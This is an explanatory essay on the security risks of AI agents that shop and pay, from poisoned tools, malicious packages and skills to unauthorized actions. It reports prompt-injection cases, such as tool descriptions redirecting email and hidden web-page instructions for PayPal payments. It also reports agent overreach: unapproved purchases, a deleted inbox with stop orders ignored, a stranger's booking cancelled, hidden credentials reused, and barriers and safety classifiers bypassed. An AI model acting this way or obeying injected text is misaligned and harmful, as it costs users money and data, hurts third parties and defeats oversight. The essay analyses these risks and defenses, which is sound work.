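In a second experiment, the agent had a trusted tool for sending email and a malicious one for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included false instructions about how to use the email tool. The agent sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without the agent ever calling the malicious tool, so a dubious tool can be dangerous even if it is never used.

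This was a laboratory demonstration on 2025 models, with no victims. Invariant Labs classifies the attack as a special form of indirect prompt injection. Better-trained models would probably resist it more often, but a model has more reason to follow a tool's description than a stranger's review, because it relies on the description to use the tool. The server can also change the description after the user has approved it. Willison describes a tool that looks safe on the first day and by the seventh is sending the user's keys to an attacker.

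### A trusted tool that changes

In September 2025, this happened to users of postmark-mcp, except that the attacker changed the tool's code, not its description. The tool was available on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25. Postmark said that the package was an impersonation and that the company had no part in it.

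The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. An agent using the tool would have named the right recipient and received confirmation that the email was sent. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that the attack affected about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That estimate may well be too high, because ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week, and anyone who stayed on an earlier version was not affected.

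### A flaw in the connecting software

Even if a tool's author is honest, the software that connects the agent to it may be unsafe. For example, mcp-remote lets applications that support only local tools connect to MCP servers on other computers. On July 9, 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514. When a server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of the login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. The affected versions didn't check the address properly, so a malicious server could send a disguised command instead, and a Windows computer would run it. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did.

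All this happened during connection setup, before the model had anything to process. Users who connected to a legitimate server without encryption were also at risk, because an attacker on the same local network could impersonate the server.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025) measures its reach in downloads, which again overstate the number of users. The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation on the day of disclosure, but this is little evidence of what happened later. In November 2026 the same entry included a forecast that gave the flaw a 77% chance of being exploited in the following 30 days,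 higher than for 99% of known flaws. People still running a version older than 0.1.16 have good reason to update.

### Add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, messages and files. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. Many skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The project warns that a skill runs "with access to your tools and your data".

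In early February 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 came from a single campaign. A typical one was advertised as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarizing videos, but its instructions required users to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs, it was usually Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Koi didn't establish how many people installed them.

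The agent could install the program itself. When Trend Micro, another security company, tried one of these skills with different models, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped. The older GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. A careful model therefore gives some protection against this kind of skill, but less against two others that Koi found, which searched a prediction market as advertised but had a backdoor hidden in the working code. Running an ordinary search gave the attacker control of the computer.

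ClawHub then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, and blocking those it judged malicious. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet", because a skill can do harm through plain instructions that contain no virus. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. One contained 22 megabytes of padding to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files.

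Two of the five made money through the agent's normal work. One posed as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend banks and brokers through links that paid commission to the skill's publisher, who could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet in a scheme to inflate the price of a token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Neither had to steal a password, so an agent that recommends products or spends money can be profitable to corrupt even if its user's files have no value to an attacker.

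An attacker can also change what a skill does after it has passed review. The security company AIR tested this in June 2026 with a harmless skill of its own. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the skill sent agents to a web address for further instructions. After the review, AIR replaced what was at that address without changing the file the scanners had checked. AIR sells protection against such attacks, so its count deserves some caution, but criminals use similar methods. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these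 skills had 1.7 million downloads.

Malware that arrives some other way can also steal an agent's stored credentials. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that malware had taken one victim's whole OpenClaw configuration, including cryptographic keys and an access token. The Hacker News (2026) explained that a thief could use the token to pose as the victim's own software, or to connect to the victim's agent from outside if the computer accepted such connections. The malware was probably looking for ordinary passwords and picked up the agent's files by accident.

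### How exposure grows with each tool

Suppose each tool has a 1% chance per year that an attacker compromises it. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has a reliable one. The formula for repeated attacks also applies here, so a user with ten tools has a chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of having at least one compromised tool within the year. The chance is 4.9% with five tools and 26% with 30.

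The calculation assumes that an attack on one tool doesn't make an attack on another more likely. Real tools often break this assumption because they share suppliers. On September 8, 2025, an attacker used a single maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that the official MCP developer kit for JavaScript and TypeScript depended on these packages indirectly. Any server built with the kit was potentially vulnerable at the same time, no matter who wrote it. The registry removed the malicious versions quickly, which limited the damage.

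The table shows how shared suppliers change the result for ten tools if each tool's own risk stays at about 1%.

| Source of the risk | At least one tool compromised | All ten compromised | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate suppliers | 9.6% | practically 0% | 0.1 |
| Half from a shared supplier, half separate | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| One shared supplier | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

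When tools share a supplier, a compromise in any given year is less likely but much more damaging. This may look like a good trade to a single user, because one compromised tool can already misdirect the others, as in the experiment with the email tool. A developer with millions of users has more reason to worry, since all of them could be hit on the same day.

### Isolation and minimal permissions

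Isolation means running a tool in a closed-off environment, such as a container, where it can reach only the files and network addresses someone has allowed. Without it, a tool on the user's computer generally has the same access as the user. Isolation would have kept the malware in many of the OpenClaw skills away from the browser's saved passwords, as long as it ran inside the container and not in the user's own terminal. Isolation also makes tools less convenient, because a tool that can't read the user's documents can't find a receipt among them, and somebody has to decide which folders and websites to allow.

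Isolation also can't stop a tool from misusing the access it needs to work. The altered postmark-mcp sent its copies as ordinary email, so a container that allowed connections only to Postmark would probably have let them through.

Minimal permissions means giving each tool only the access its task requires. A tool for finding the shoe size needs to read old receipts but not to send or delete email. Straiker, a security company, recommends authorizing each tool separately. The agent will then sometimes stop halfway through a task because it lacks a permission, and the user has to grant it or do that step by hand. Users who tire of this may allow everything, which removes the protection.

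For shopping, it would make sense to separate searching from paying. One agent could have the many tools needed to compare products, and another could have only the payment tool and receive a shop, an item and a price. A bad search tool could still recommend an overpriced pair of shoes, but it couldn't alter the payment tool's description or read the card details. The paying agent couldn't search the user's email to check the shoe size.

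### Pinned versions and vetted lists

Pinning a tool means keeping it at one version so that an update can't change it unnoticed. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft. But pinning can also leave users exposed, as it would have with mcp-remote 0.1.15, which had a critical flaw that the next version fixed. Users therefore have to decide which updates to accept, often before anyone knows which are harmful.

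Pinning is also harder than it looks. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported that in tests at the security company Corelight, a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. The pin covered the server's own code but not the 69 packages it relied on, and 23 of those changed. Corelight then froze everything on five servers, and nothing changed in 457 launches over two weeks. But when it was frozen, one server had 40 packages older than the current releases, some of them important for security. Someone has to keep checking frozen software for newly discovered flaws, and the Corelight engineer who ran the tests does this every night for the servers he maintains.

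Even a complete pin works only if the agent enforces it. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the approved version of an add-on but didn't verify what they received, so an attacker who controlled the add-on's repository could supply different code. Marketplaces couldn't fully fix this, and users had to update their agents. A pin also doesn't help when the tool runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change the code at any time. The agent's software can still store a fingerprint of each tool's description and stop if the description changes, as Invariant Labs recommends, but then every harmless rewording needs a new approval.

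The last measure is a vetted list, which lets the agent use only tools that someone has examined. Bishop Fox, a security testing company, advises organizations to keep their own registry, treat community packages as untrusted and review each one again before updating it. This would exclude most of the fake skills on ClawHub, but the reviews take skilled labor and delay useful updates. Automatic scanning is cheaper, but AIR's test skill and the five that Unit 42 found show how much it can miss. A company can examine the dozen tools its staff rely on, but a shopping agent might need tools from thousands of shops, and a strict list will mostly limit it to the large ones.

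## Unintended actions without an attacker

An unintended action is one that the user did not want and that no attacker caused. An agent can do damage this way even when every page it reads is trustworthy and every tool works as it should. Defenses against attackers do little to prevent such actions, because there is no hostile text to detect or malicious tool to remove.

Unintended actions fall into three categories. In a mistake of fact, the agent is wrong about the world, such as when it orders a British size 9 for someone who wears an American 9. In a misreading of authority, the agent does something the user hasn't allowed, such as buying the shoes when the user only asked it to find them. In overreach, the agent bypasses a limit to finish the task. For example, if a payment fails because the user's card has a $50 cap, the agent might pay with a second card it finds saved in the browser.

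It can be hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate workaround by the action alone. The charge on the second card looks the same whether the agent thought the failed payment was a technical fault or recognized the cap and went around it. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card (2026) that it classifies such behavior by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

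### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model ran without mitigations and made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

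- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two tasks, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

Most of these look like mistakes of fact, and none is clearly overreach. The errors involving money aren't necessarily the worst. The wrong meal probably cost a few dollars, while the wrong date could have made someone miss a dose.

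With only 100 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%, and the rate of the more serious errors from 2% to 11%, even if the tasks were a random sample of what people ask agents to do. They weren't, because OpenAI was predicting how people would use a product that didn't exist yet. The test also mixed purchases with other tasks, so it doesn't give an error rate for purchases.

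Even so, it shows that the model was too unreliable to leave unattended. At a rate of 5%, someone who gave it one task a day would get a hard-to-undo error about every 20 days. OpenAI reported that having the agent ask for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%.

### A dozen eggs for $31

The confirmations didn't always work. In a column republished by the NZ Herald, a *Washington Post* columnist describes asking the released version of Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed to log in to grocery services to search them, and the columnist let it, without considering that the accounts had saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, which had a $20 minimum order, and then moved on to Instacart. The columnist walked away, and a few minutes later a credit card app sent an alert because Operator had bought a dozen eggs.

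The eggs cost $13.19, and Operator had added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. With delivery, service and bag fees, the total came to $31.43.

Operator misread its authority when it bought the eggs, since the columnist had asked it only to find them. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask first. Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If it had asked for approval using that figure, the columnist might have agreed without knowing that the real total was almost $12 higher.

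Operator made a similar mistake with the columnist's internet bill. It missed a minus sign and reported a plan for $13 a month, when the plan was $13 cheaper than the current $68. When the columnist asked for the full price, Operator got it right and also found in the fine print that the price would later rise by $16.

### An instruction that disappeared

A year later, an agent exceeded its authority because it had lost the instruction to wait for approval. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw had sorted a small test inbox well for weeks, so she connected it to her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. Some reports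 say it wiped the whole inbox.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software compresses, or compacts, the earlier text, and details can get lost. Ahmed (2026) explains in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the test inbox was small enough to avoid this, but the real one wasn't. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, while the agent evidently still had the task of cleaning up the inbox.

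This is the most likely explanation, but Yue wasn't sure it was complete. She had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, and thought she might have missed one.

She also couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she told it to stop twice, in different words, before running to the computer and ending the program there. Continuing was overreach if the model had received those orders, but not if they were still waiting in a queue.

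If someone lets an agent pay for things, a spending limit given in conversation can disappear in the same way. Even a perfectly obedient model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its record. Testing on a small account doesn't reveal the problem, because it appears only when there is enough material to fill the context window. OpenClaw saved Yue's rule to a memory file afterward, which protects the text from compaction but still relies on the model to follow it.

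### Unauthorized transactions in newer models

OpenAI published the closest newer counterpart to the Operator test in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It tested four models in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The models ran with and without a confirmation policy, which tells them in writing when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

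The table shows how often each model made unauthorized transactions.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

These rates can be used to compare models, or the same model with and without the policy. They aren't comparable with Operator's 13%, because OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble but meant Operator's tasks to be typical. They also don't show how often an ordinary purchase would go wrong.

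The policy reduced Sol's rate by about four-fifths without changing the model, which suggests that Sol could often do the task properly but had misjudged when it needed permission. A pause for approval could also have caught some factual mistakes. Astra needed the policy much less, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions. With the policy in place, as it is by default for users, Astra's advantage over Terra almost disappeared.

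Across all the harmful outcomes that OpenAI counted, including data leaks and messages the user hadn't authorized, Astra's rate was 3.0% with the policy and Sol's was 8.0%.

### A stranger's place on a waitlist

On August 10, 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had overreached while booking gym classes. Andrew Bird, the head of AI at an Australian software company, had asked the OpenClaw agent to book popular classes for him. According to Fox News, the agent found that the booking software didn't properly enforce some of its restrictions, and reserved classes several weeks beyond the permitted period. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months rather than weeks.

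Later, Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the software let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. The agent told Bird, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cancellation went through, and Bird moved up to third. He immediately asked the agent to undo it, but it couldn't put the other customer back.

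The agent reported that the software lacked a check on canceling other people's reservations, so it had identified both the missing safeguard and the stranger who would lose a place. It could have told Bird about the flaw without trying it on anyone. Bird's question was somewhat ambiguous, since people often ask whether something is possible when they want it done. But even a clear order to move him up wouldn't normally include permission to remove somebody else.

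ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Here the shortcut didn't achieve the objective, because Bird was still two places from the top.

The gym software was also at fault, and a properly secured system would have rejected the request. The details come largely from Bird and his agent's messages. Information Age notes that Bird works for a company that sells AI products, so he may have had an interest in the publicity. The company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security issues.

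### Overreach in recent system cards

OpenAI tested how often its models overreach by starting them in the middle of a work task, just after they had run into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off the outer safeguards that might have stopped the agents. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra's lower rate can't be the result of practice on it.

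Sol also overreached in real use inside OpenAI. The company describes a job that stopped because it couldn't read its files in cloud storage. The user had asked Sol to keep the work running, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. This resembles the example of the second saved card, since the user wanted the result but had never authorized Sol to use those credentials.

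Anthropic's figures are much lower. When the company monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and they were aimed at completing the user's task. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the same upper bound.

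The two companies counted different things. OpenAI's test included only runs in which the agent had just met a barrier, while Anthropic's total also includes routine work with no barrier to get around. A completion is also much smaller than a task. If a task takes 50 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of overreach, about 0.5% of tasks will include at least one instance. The actual share could be lower, because Anthropic's measured rate is below 0.01% and the instances may cluster in a few difficult tasks, or higher, because monitoring can miss instances.

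In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, they apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Why better models can still overreach

Mistakes of fact should become rarer as models improve, because a better model reads the screen more accurately and is more likely to notice a missing fee. Overreach won't necessarily become rarer, because a more capable agent can keep trying for longer and will find more ways around a limit. Whether it uses them depends on how its developer trained it and what instructions it has.

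The move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol fits this account. Sol made slightly fewer factual errors in conversations where users had reported errors. But in simulated coding work, it more often did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, though the absolute rates remained low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was part of the reason, and saw a stronger effect when the instructions emphasized persistence. It also found that Sol tended to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others and cleared those, possibly destroying unsaved work.

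Differences within the GPT-5.6 family support the same conclusion, but less clearly. OpenAI found that larger models tended to be more factual, yet Sol, the most capable of the three, made the most unauthorized transactions without the policy. But Luna made more of them than Terra, so there is no simple trend with capability.

Overreach does not necessarily increase with capability. Astra is more capable than Sol, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had changed the training to penalize unauthorized actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports similar progress at Anthropic, where the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8%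 for Mythos Preview.

Improving a model's understanding doesn't seem to be enough without such training. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. If that is right, explaining to the model that an action crosses a line would give it no new information.

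The three cases mostly support this. A current model would probably have read the minus sign on the internet bill correctly and added up the fees for the eggs. It might still make such errors, since Opus 5 states false facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. Whether it would have bought the eggs depends more on how well it follows a rule to ask first. For Yue's inbox, a larger context window would have delayed compaction, and a better summary might have kept her instruction, so greater capability could have helped the agent avoid misreading its authority.

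In the gym case, a weaker agent would probably have reported that the class was full. Finding the flaw in the booking software took some skill, and more of that skill would have made the cancellation easier. A better-trained model might have stopped once it found the flaw, but in OpenAI's test even Astra kept going past a barrier in about one run in five.

As overreach becomes rarer, each instance can also do more damage. *Section 4a*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model both its best-aligned so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. People also give better agents more to do. If the rate of overreach halves while users assign four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles.

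## Could an agent empty a bank account?

People often use an emptied bank account as an example of why AI agents are risky. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes how an attacker could hide commands on a web page that make an agent share a user's emails or drain the user's account. Hijacking the agent is only one step toward taking the money. The user's loss also depends on how the agent can pay and what happens after it attempts a payment.

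### Five conditions for a total loss

Suppose the user of the shopping agent has $8,000 in a bank account. For the agent to lose all of it, five things must be true:

1. The agent has access to the account, through a signed-in session, a stored password or some other credential that allows payments.
2. An attacker hijacks the agent, or the agent makes a serious mistake.
3. The agent can pay without a further check, so neither the user nor a separate program has to approve the payment.
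4. The bank doesn't stop the payment.
5. Nobody can recover the money afterward.

If any of these is false, the user keeps the money or gets it back. A shopping agent doesn't need a bank login, since a stored card is enough to buy shoes. An agent that can pay usually has to ask first, as in ChatGPT Atlas's "Watch mode", which Nolan mentions.

Some invented figures show how much the later conditions matter. Suppose an attack on an agent with full access has a 1% chance of hijacking it, and one in ten hijacked agents can pay without approval. Suppose also that the bank lets half of those payments through, and the user never recovers half of the payments that go through. The chance that an attack costs the user money is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. If the agent needs no approval and nobody can stop or reverse the payment, the chance is 1 in 100.

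Several protections can fail together. If a bank emails a code to confirm a large transfer and the agent can read the user's mailbox, a hijacked agent can look up the code. The user may have connected the mailbox months earlier so the agent could find a shoe size, without thinking of it as part of the bank's security.

An attack is also more likely than an honest mistake to empty the account. Most mistakes involve the price of one purchase, like the $31 eggs, and the money goes to a shop that has a reason to deal with complaints. An attacker can try to take the whole balance and send it to someone who will quickly move it elsewhere.

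### A card, a bank transfer and a crypto wallet

If an attacker hijacks an agent that can pay without approval, the possible loss depends on the means of payment, as the table shows.

| What the agent can use | Most the user can lose | What can still prevent or undo the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the bank account | $0 | The agent can't pay |
| Card with a total limit of $200 | $200 | The card issuer can refuse the payment, and the user can dispute it |
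| Bank transfer | $8,000, or less if the bank caps transfers | The bank can hold the transfer or try to recall it |
| Crypto wallet holding $8,000 | $8,000 | Usually only the recipient can return the money |

The card limit works even if every other protection fails, but it has to cap total spending. If it capped only individual payments, an attacker could take the $8,000 in 40 payments of $200.

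With a bank transfer, the agent can reach the whole balance, but the bank still has a chance to stop it. The bank knows the customer's usual payments, and fraud checks are meant to catch transfers of nearly everything to a new recipient. If the transfer goes through, a recall may fail once the recipient has moved the money elsewhere.

No bank checks transfers from a crypto wallet, and the owner has little hope of recovering lost money. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can sign a transfer. The computers that run the network check that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough, then add the transfer to a permanent record. They don't check whether the owner intended it, and no intermediary can delay or cancel it. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and an exchange may block stolen funds that arrive there, but a user can't count on either.

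### The agent that gave away 52 million tokens

The closest real case so far involved a crypto wallet and no attacker. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading services. A stranger created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The cryptocurrency was a memecoin, a token whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets.

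Pash told the story under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. When people begged the agent for money online, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send it to them. Then the agent's session crashed because one message contained a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The message stayed in the record, so the provider kept rejecting the agent's requests. OpenClaw normally has the model save important facts before it compacts a long conversation, but the model wasn't working, so it never saved them.

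Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed giving tokens away, but it had lost track of the 52 million it already owned. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and checked the balance only afterward. It assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought and sent everything to the user.

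Pash first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that there hadn't been one. The user may have made up the story, but the request was for only $320, which doesn't explain the size of the payment. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the payment to a decimal error, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000. Pash's version is more convincing, because a decimal error would be unlikely to produce an amount that matched the agent's whole holding.

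Estimates of the loss vary. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, at $441,000. Finance Magnates and 36crypto valued the tokens at about $250,000. Each figure is a market value, the number of tokens times the price of one. The higher figures imply a price of about 0.85 cents per token and the lower ones about 0.48 cents. The sources probably used prices from different times, since a new memecoin's price can double or halve within hours. According to pashpashpash, publicity about the mistake pushed the token's total value above its earlier level within an hour.

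The recipient made only about $40,000, between 9% and 16% of the tokens' reported values. 36crypto reports that they sold the tokens within fifteen minutes, but there were too few buyers for 5% of the entire supply at near the market price.

It is also doubtful that Pash lost much, because the tokens had been a gift. The agent earned fees when people traded the token, and by the end of the day its wallet held more than $300,000. If a thief took $8,000 from an ordinary saver's bank account, the thief would get the full $8,000 and the saver would earn no fees from the publicity.

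Even so, Lobstar Wilde met all the conditions for losing all its tokens. It had access and made a mistake, nobody had to approve the transfer, no bank could stop it, and it couldn't be reversed. Pash understood the software well and still overlooked the risk. A $500 transfer limit enforced outside the model would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if nobody had foreseen the crash.

### AI agents inside US bank accounts

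Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on October 22, that major US banks were detecting unauthorized AI agents inside customer accounts. According to unnamed sources, some agents had attempted actions that appeared to go beyond what their users had asked for. Some had also contacted the banks' call centers.

"Unauthorized" mostly meant that the customer had agreed to the access but the bank hadn't. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills says that "a lot of cases" were just customers giving their username or password to an agent that the bank hadn't vetted, and that most banks' rules forbid this.

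The evidence that agents were acting on their own is weaker. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Sources told Axios that the bank had begun blocking third-party agents, but this could have been a precaution. Many banks also can't tell whether a customer requested what an agent is doing, so customers may have requested some of the suspicious actions.

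Some banks had already announced restrictions. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes two other policies. Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions, but customers can share read-only information with certain providers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents make, and it wants a person to give approval before any money leaves an account.

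Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving toward it, according to Mills. They already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this access. An agent with read-only access can warn a customer about an unusually large bill but can't pay it. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't use it to take money from that account, but may still learn the balance and recent payments, which would help make a scam convincing. Read-only access also doesn't protect a card or wallet that the customer has connected elsewhere.

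A ban on agents that use a customer's password is hard to enforce because some agents look like ordinary Chrome browsers to a website. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer had authorized one. An agent that moves savings to an account with a higher interest rate can also look like a thief, since both send a large sum to a new destination.

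That kind of transfer gives banks a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-yielding products. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing payment protects customers from theft, but also makes it harder for an agent to move their savings automatically to a competitor. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are, though the banks' security concerns may well be genuine.

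Wells Fargo's new terms make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause under which the bank treats an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer "without further verification". Customers therefore can't rely on the bank to ask whether an agent understood them correctly, though the bank may still run its ordinary fraud checks. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes similar warnings that customers bear the risk if someone hacks their agent or it makes a mistake.

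### No confirmed case so far

No confirmed case of an AI agent emptying a customer's bank account appears to have become public by early December 2026. Even TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, published five days after the Axios report, acknowledged that there was "no confirmed epidemic" of emptied savings accounts.

The lack of reported cases is some evidence that such thefts are rare, because victims would have good reason to complain and journalists were already interested in the subject. But banks that can't recognize an agent may record such a theft as ordinary fraud. Existing protections also make it hard to draw conclusions about autonomous purchasing. If most agents have to ask before paying and several banks try to keep them out, few agents will be able to empty an account. Such losses seem to be rare under those restrictions, but they might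 become more common if the restrictions were removed.

### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

Some websites already contain instructions meant for agents with access to money. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites where the security company Forcepoint found prompt injections. One had directions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, including the payment link and the steps to follow, in a part of the page's code that visitors don't normally see. Another used hidden information about the page to steer agents toward a payment link at Stripe, a payment processor.

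Sewani argues that the PayPal instructions were too specific to be just a probe, and that whoever wrote them meant agents to carry them out immediately. This is plausible, but Sewani doesn't report that any agent paid. The attack would succeed only if an agent was signed in to PayPal, had $5,000 available and could pay without approval. Some of the other sites look more like jokes or experiments, including one that told AI systems to write a poem about corn. Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in presenting them as serious.

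Google published a larger study in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and credits the PayPal finding to Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. The number of malicious prompt injections it detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave only the relative increase, so the total could still be small. It found the attacks unsophisticated, and most seemed to come from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

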